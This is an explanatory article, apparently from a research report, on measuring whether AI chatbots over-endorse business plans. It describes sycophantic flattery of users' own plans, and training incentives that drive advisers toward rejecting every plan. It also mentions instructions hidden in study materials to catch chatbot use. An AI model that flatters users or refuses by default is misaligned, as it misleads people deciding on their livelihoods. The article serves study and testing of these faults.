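The human forecasters read the same summaries. The researchers recruited 368 managers through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and asked each to judge three pairs. They logged keystrokes and hid instructions in the summaries for language models to use special words, to catch anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot. They combined the answers of the 346 managers left after exclusions into one ranking. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as venture capital or banking, ranked all 30 projects on paper during a recorded video call.

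The main score is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of projects, and d is the difference between a project's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0 on average.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
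| Average of the 19 models | 0.51 | not reported |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

(The paper also gives 60% for the best investor, but 67% fits a correlation of 0.45 better.) The formula implies that Gemini typically misplaced a project by about six places, compared with about nine for the best investor and 12 for a random order. Averaging Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a correlation of 0.67, so adding the investor's judgment made the best model's ranking less accurate.

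### What 30 projects can show

The models' lead over the managers is convincing. Gemini's correlation was 0.55 higher than the managers', with a p-value of 0.001, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two were equally good. But no manager saw more than six projects, so their combined ranking is weak evidence of how well one manager would do with all 30.

The lead over the best investor is less certain. That gap was 0.29, with a p-value of 0.063, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Csaszar and colleagues count it as significant at a looser threshold of 0.10. The calculation also doesn't account for Gemini being the best of 19 models, and the top scorer in a large field has usually been a bit lucky. Choosing the best of three investors has the same effect, but a smaller one. A study would need about 70 projects to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.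 Stronger evidence for the models is that their average score was above the best investor's, though three investors recruited from one business school are a small sample.

Some models scored much lower on a second set of 26 projects. GPT-5 Mini fell from 0.71 to 0.49 and Gemini from 0.74 to 0.63. The best score reported for this set was 0.69, from GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high. Scores fell partly because the second set was harder, with far more projects raising almost identical small amounts. The models' rankings in the two sets had a correlation of 0.54, so the tournament is a rough guide to which model is best. No people took part in the second round, so the finding that models beat humans still depends on the first 30 projects.

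The test was also slightly less prospective than it sounds, because the projects had already been raising money for two to eight weeks, and three closed on 1 or 2 November, while predictions were still under way. The summaries hid the totals, but a team whose campaign was going well may already have improved its page.

The main limitation for measuring over-endorsement is that the model had to choose between two projects, so it could not reject both. A model that would rate all 30 projects as excellent would get the same score as one that would rate them all as hopeless, provided that both put them in the same order.

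The researchers could have tested for this by asking how likely each project was to reach its goal. By their figures, 11 of the 30 did. If an adviser had given the projects an average chance of 80%, that would have implied 24 successes, and luck could hardly explain the difference of 13.

### Pledges are not profits

The money pledged in any crowdfunding campaign measures how much the project appealed to backers, not whether the venture succeeded. Csaszar and colleagues call fundraising "a meaningful but incomplete proxy" for how a venture performs.

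Ranking campaigns by the amount pledged can put a failed one above a successful one, because Kickstarter collects the money only if a project reaches its goal. HumaneCheck, an app that grades foods on animal welfare, attracted $13,172 in pledges towards a goal of $25,000, so it received nothing. It still ranks above Soloist, a music app that passed its $10,000 goal with $11,165. A forecaster who ranked Soloist higher would be marked wrong on that pair.

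The amounts raised were also extremely uneven. A ring for controlling a computer raised $481,926 and a modular vacuum cleaner raised $428,684, together more than two-thirds of the total for all 30. Csaszar and colleagues also scored forecasters by how much money their top five picks raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised. The managers got 85% and the best investor 50%, although the investor had done better on rank correlation. The managers must have had both big projects in their top five and the investor can have had only one, so a single product decided which of them scored higher on this measure.

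### When the results come too late

Kickstarter projects suit a forward test because they finish within weeks. The results that matter more to owners take much longer.

| Result | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Money pledged on Kickstarter | up to 4 weeks from the prediction |
| Early sales and publicity of startups in an accelerator | 3 months |
| A Series A after a Product Hunt launch | 18 months |
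| A small firm's survival and profits, as in the Nigerian competition | 3 years |
| A sale, listing or funding above $500 million, as in VCBench | 8 years |

Models change much faster than plans produce results. The tournament tested GPT-5 in the autumn of 2025. By September 2026, *Forecast-Dojo* was testing GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If the cook's café had been in a forward test that began with GPT-5, its three-year result would arrive in late 2028, when few people would still be using that model.

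One response is to score an earlier outcome. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) followed 196 startups that joined Y Combinator in winter 2026 and scored them about three months later, just before they presented to investors. It based the score on revenue, users and similar signs of progress if a startup had disclosed them, and otherwise on how often the startup's web address appeared on Google.

Only 11 startups had disclosed any progress, so most of the scores are just counts of Google mentions. The only forecaster Benhenda has tested so far is a simple rule, not an AI adviser. The rule picks the 20 startups with the most mentions before the programme's application deadline. Fourteen of its picks finished in the top 20, but this mostly shows that startups with a lot of publicity in the autumn still had a lot in the spring.

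These newer tests also cover either startups that an accelerator had already selected or questions from prediction markets. There appears to be no published forward test in which ordinary owners ask a chatbot whether to go ahead with a plan and researchers then follow what happens.

Starting now, a tester could collect 200 plans every six months from people about to open a business, record the current chatbots' verdicts, and survey the owners after three months, one year and three years. The three-year results would come too late to be useful for judging the models that gave the first verdicts, but they would show whether the three-month results had predicted them well enough to be used for judging the newest model.

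The old plans would also remain somewhat useful. Suppose 40 of the first 100 businesses survive for three years, and a chatbot released later endorses 85 of the 100 plans. At least 45 of the plans it endorsed were for businesses that closed, regardless of what it had read about them in training.

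## Telling excessive endorsement from honest error

A chatbot that endorses dozens of plans that later fail may be flattering the people asking. It may also be taking the plans' claims at face value, such as the cook's forecast of 80 customers a day, or it may lack information about how few cafés last. All three produce the same wrong endorsement, so a tester can't identify the cause by comparing verdicts with results.

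Why a chatbot overrates a plan matters because the remedies differ. Telling it how many cafés survive would help if it didn't know, but would do little about flattery. Only flattery depends on who is asking. A chatbot that believes the pitch or misjudges the odds is making an honest error, in the sense that it would say the same thing no matter whose plan it was.

### The same plan with three owners

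A tester can separate flattery from honest error by changing how the user introduces each past plan. In one version the user says the plan is their own, in another that it belongs to a stranger, and in a third that it is their own but they have doubts about it. Everything else stays the same, including the question at the end. Each version goes into a separate conversation, and the adviser states a probability of success each time.

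The tester then splits the adviser's average error on users' own plans into two parts:

error on own plans = (average for own − average for a stranger's) + (average for a stranger's − share that succeeded)

An adviser's error has two parts. The first is the shift due to ownership of the plan, and the second is the error that remains when the plan's owner isn't in the conversation. In this invented example, three advisers judge 100 café plans, of which 20 succeeded.

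| How the tester presents the plans | Flattering adviser | Trusting adviser | Uninformed adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| A stranger's | 25% | 58% | 59% |
| The user's own, with doubts | 12% | 55% | 57% |
| A stranger's, without unsupported claims | 24% | 27% | 56% |
| A stranger's, with the success rate stated | 22% | 50% | 24% |

All three advisers overestimate users' own plans by 40 percentage points. The fact that the plan is the user's own accounts for 35 of those points with the flattering adviser, but only 2 with the trusting adviser and 1 with the uninformed one.

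The tester needs two more versions of the stranger's plan to tell the trusting adviser from the uninformed one. The first leaves out claims that nothing in the file supports, which lowers the trusting adviser's estimate from 58% to 27%. The second adds that one café in five succeeds, which lowers the uninformed adviser's estimate from 59% to 24%. Real advisers probably have all three faults to some degree, so the tester should expect several smaller drops instead of one large one.

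The flattering adviser gives plans whose owners have doubts a 12% chance of success, which is too low. It agrees with the doubts just as it agreed with the enthusiasm, so it might tell a hesitant cook that a good plan is bad. An adviser can also flatter users and still look well calibrated. If it gave strangers' plans a 5% chance and users' own plans 20%, its estimates for users would match the results on average, because the flattery would cancel out its pessimism.

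It is reasonable for an adviser to respond somewhat to a user's doubts, since a user who has visited a property may have noticed damp. The tester should keep the doubts vague, because a specific worry, such as one about the rent, adds information to the plan. The tester should ask for both a probability and a verdict, because an adviser might give a plan a 25% chance whoever owns it, yet recommend going ahead only when the plan is the user's own.

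Measuring the shift takes fewer plans than measuring the error, because luck affects the results but not the shift. If the difference between an adviser's two estimates for the same plan has a standard deviation of 20 points, about 30 plans would give the usual 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 10 points. Detecting a 10-point error by comparing estimates with results would take about 125 plans.

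Testers can also measure the shift on plans written last week, which have no results yet. This helps because an adviser's memory of how an old plan turned out can hide its flattery.

### How wording changes the answer

There appears to be no published test of this kind on business plans with known results, but researchers have changed the framing of opinions and personal questions while keeping the content the same. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote 40 yes/no questions without clear answers, on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They turned each question into ten statements. Some were plain, while others began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", or described what "the user" believed.

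GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all 440 prompts, and two language models graded the replies for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and replies to statements scored about 3.6 points higher (24 percentage points). Scores were higher for "I believe" than for a plain statement, and slightly higher still for "I am convinced". They were also somewhat higher when the prompt expressed a belief in the first person than when it attributed the same belief to "the user".

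The scale's design probably explains part of the 24-point gap. The scale penalises excessive agreement, and a question about whether firm pasta is better than soft contains no opinion to agree with. The topics also had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the more agreeable replies were worse advice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, adds that the prompts were synthetic and that each conversation had only one turn.

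A tester who changes whose plan it is should phrase both versions as questions or both as statements, because "Should I open this café?" and "I'm going to open this café" might get different verdicts even from an adviser that ignores ownership. Rewriting statements as questions before the model answered reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic, so developers could try the same with plans.

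Other studies are closer to the ownership swap. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared first-person opinions with the same opinions attributed to someone else. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which first-person opinions produced more sycophancy. *SyPS* (2026) measures how far a model's answers move from a neutral version when the user sounds certain or pleads for approval. Its cases include Reddit quarrels, which have no later result to check, so it does not measure whether the changed answers are wrong.

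Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows why testers should also look at what people do with the advice. Participants opened their chats with a standard message, which they could edit, describing the task and which way they were leaning. When the researchers sent the chatbot these messages unedited, it was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. This is much like an ownership swap, because the facts stay the same and only the user's position changes.

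Yet in the full experiment, the chats narrowed the gap in choices between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who had no chat. The most likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentioned things people had overlooked. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more supportive, this benefit almost disappeared, though the chats still didn't push people further towards their first leanings.

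The balance of arguments predicted the effect on choices better than flattering language did. A tester should therefore count the arguments for and against a plan rather than judge an adviser by its warmth. The experiment's tasks included dividing small sums of money and pricing lottery tickets, and the conversations lasted at most four minutes, so someone who has planned a café for two years may be harder to persuade than the participants were.

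### Forty-seven endorsements out of 50

An early test on startups with known results found extreme over-endorsement. In *SSFF* (2024, revised 2025), Wang, Ihlamur and Alican present the Startup Success Forecasting Framework, a team of AI agents that imitates a venture capital firm. They tested it on 50 startups, 10 of which had succeeded, defined as reaching a valuation above $500 million. The models saw information about the founders and a description of under 100 words.

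For comparison, GPT-4o was given the same cases on its own. It endorsed all 10 successes with a precision of 21.28%, which means it endorsed 47 startups in total. The other counts in this table are also calculated from the paper's percentages.

| | Successes endorsed (of 10) | Failures endorsed (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 10 | 37 | 26% |
| Framework using GPT-4o | 10 | 33 | 34% |
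| Framework using GPT-4o-mini | 9 | 24 | 50% |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 80% |

Fifty startups are too few to rank these systems reliably, but they are enough to show that, under these conditions, GPT-4o approved most of the startups that failed, since the 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from about 80% to 97%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied too heavily on founders' claims. This is a guess, because they didn't remove the claims to see whether the verdicts changed. GPT-4o may equally have overestimated how common $500 million companies are. In *VCBench*, which used the same $500 million threshold, GPT-4o endorsed only about 5% of founders. The cases and instructions differed, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause, but it does show that a model's endorsement rate isn't fixed.

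The framework is meant to correct both faults. Its instructions include a warning that many startups describe themselves well and few succeed, but also a table in which even the least experienced founders succeed 24% of the time. That rate is high because Wang and colleagues built the table from equal numbers of successes and failures. At the test's success rate of 20%, the same data would imply about 7% for those founders. The framework may therefore have endorsed too many startups partly because the table overstated founders' chances of success.

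Researchers have run similar tests on more recent models, but none isolates the cause. In *DealsFlow*, Tang and Carson (2026) had GPT-6 Luna score 142 companies that a British fund had backed at least three years earlier. The 43 companies that the fund had written off averaged 67.5 out of 100, and the 22 now worth more than twice the investment averaged 79.8. The model distinguished the two groups to some extent, but it still gave the failures fairly high scores. However, a score of 67.5 doesn't mean a 67.5% chance of success, and every company had already persuaded the fund to invest.

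Tang and Carson also capped the scores for claims about the market, finances, customers and competition when no outside source supported them. This lowered the failures' average by less than a point. The small drop doesn't rule out trust in founders as the problem, because the cap for early-stage companies was 78, well above the failures' average, and Tang and Carson had told the model not to deduct points for missing evidence.

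A second reading by the same model, which could only lower scores, made more difference, taking about four points off the failures and one off the successes. But the model had access to current company records and undated web searches, and its training data ran to May 2026, so the second reading may have worked partly by using signs of what had happened to the companies.

In *PHBench*, the prompt stated the base rate, and the Gemini models almost never gave a launch more than a 50% chance. A tester who counted only estimates above 50% as endorsements would have recorded almost none. Nobody ran the same models without the base rate, so we can't tell how much stating it affected their estimates.

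### Training an adviser on past results

A developer with hundreds of past plans may want to use the results to train an adviser as well as test it. In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question several times, each answer receives a score, called a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

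This reward measures only accuracy, so when few plans succeed, it trains the adviser to reject every plan, even that of the pensioner who needed only a 10% chance of success.

A model that rarely answers yes also has few chances to learn when yes is right. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on puzzles in which the right action was sometimes rare. In each training run, the model learned the rare action everywhere or not at all. The chance of learning it depended on how many groups of attempts included one in which that action succeeded, and about 35 such groups gave a 50% chance.

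Suppose 50 of 1,000 business plans deserve a yes, and a model judges each plan eight times, answering yes once in every 100 attempts. Only about four groups of eight attempts would contain a rewarded yes, so the model would need roughly nine passes through the plans to reach the threshold of 35 such groups. That threshold may be quite different for tasks other than puzzles.

Training on equal numbers of successes and failures would discourage refusal, but it would also teach the model to overestimate plans' chances. If one plan in five succeeds, each success would count four times as much as it should, and the model would learn to rate a plan with a 20% chance of success at 50%.

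Examples placed in a prompt can bias a model too. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) describes how models tend to repeat whichever answer is most common among the examples. An adviser shown a long list of failed cafés might reject the next one just because "failed" was the most common answer.

### Rewards for honest probabilities

A better approach is to have the adviser state a probability and reward it with a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which the best policy is to state the true chance. The Brier score is one. If a plan's true chance is p and the adviser states q, then

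expected Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term comes from luck and doesn't depend on what the adviser says. The adviser can reduce only the first term, which is zero when q equals p. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened. The next table applies both scores to a plan with a 20% chance of success. Lower scores are better, and only estimates above 50% count as a yes.

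| Stated chance | Verdicts correct | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 0.196 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 80% | 0.183 | 0.64 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 80% | 0.200 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.520 | 1.33 |

A reward for correct verdicts treats forecasts of 1% and 40% alike, while both scoring rules favour 20%. The logarithmic score protects better against blanket refusal because it heavily penalises an adviser that calls a plan almost hopeless and turns out to be wrong. However, it also lets one lucky success by a terrible plan have a large effect on training.

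*SanSi* (2026) creates the same incentive for a model that picks an answer. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to the answer it picked. If the model gives "no" a 95% probability for a plan with a 20% chance of success, the average reward for "no" is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15, so training makes "no" less likely. At 60%, the average reward is +0.20, so training makes "no" more likely. At 80%, the true chance of failure, the average reward is zero and training pushes the probability neither up nor down.

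Other developers add a proper score to the ordinary reward for being correct. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports a proof that, with suitable scoring rules, this combination encourages accurate and calibrated answers. For a plan with a 20% chance of success, the most accurate answer is still no, so the cook would also need to see the probability.

Proper scoring rules don't remove the noise that luck adds. In the earlier example, half of all plans have a 20% chance of success and half have 5%. An adviser that gives every plan 12.5% has an expected Brier score of 0.109, and one that gives each plan its true chance scores 0.104. A test would need about 580 plans to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, so a model trained on a small collection will mostly learn the base rate.

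### When the training method undoes the scoring rule

GRPO, a popular training method, can distort the incentive that a proper scoring rule creates. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for a group of answers to the same question, then divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can change the probability the model learns to state.

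Applied to a yes/no result, with large groups of answers that differ only slightly, their formula implies roughly that

odds the training aims for = true odds × odds the model currently states

A plan with a 20% chance of success has odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If the model correctly states 20%, training pushes it towards odds of 0.0625, or about 6%. Once the model states 6%, training pushes it lower. The stated chance for any plan with less than an even chance drifts towards zero, so a developer could choose a good scoring rule and still end up with an adviser that always says no.

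*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO made models highly overconfident about chance events, while two other training methods left them well calibrated. Ye and colleagues removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards but kept the comparison with the group average. In their tests, this improved the model's probabilities without significantly changing how often its top answer was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

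With suitable rewards, training on real results can improve forecasts. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, improved one model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. Ye and colleagues trained a model on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. On later questions, its accuracy rose from 42% to 50% and its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the Brier score adds up the errors on every answer option, and giving all options equal chances would have scored 0.771. These were public events that attracted news coverage and betting, while few cafés attract either.

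Under any scoring rule, a model can earn rewards by remembering results. If it recalls that a café closed, it can give a 0% chance of survival and get a perfect score without learning anything about judging plans. Ye and colleagues avoided this by training only on events from after the model's release. *FutureWorld* (2026) goes further and trains on questions that are still open when the model answers, giving the reward once the result is known. Using this method for cafés would mean waiting a long time for results.

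For older material, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests using events that models recall poorly or inventing alternative versions of events. Invented results would remove the memory problem, but the model would then learn their inventors' beliefs about which plans succeed.

Training can also introduce outcome bias. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model on a single result can encourage reasoning that rationalises what happened. If a café with a reckless plan survives by luck, the reward strengthens whatever argument led the model to endorse the plan. A developer with only a few hundred plans may therefore reinforce some bad arguments.

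An adviser that learns accurate probabilities from neutral descriptions may still flatter a user who says "this is my plan". Developers could include all three openings from the ownership swap in the training data, with the same result attached to each. A proper scoring rule would then reward the same probability whoever owned the plan. To check that the adviser hadn't just learned to recognise those openings, a tester would need new plans and new wording. For example, a user might mention only at the end that the lease is in their name.
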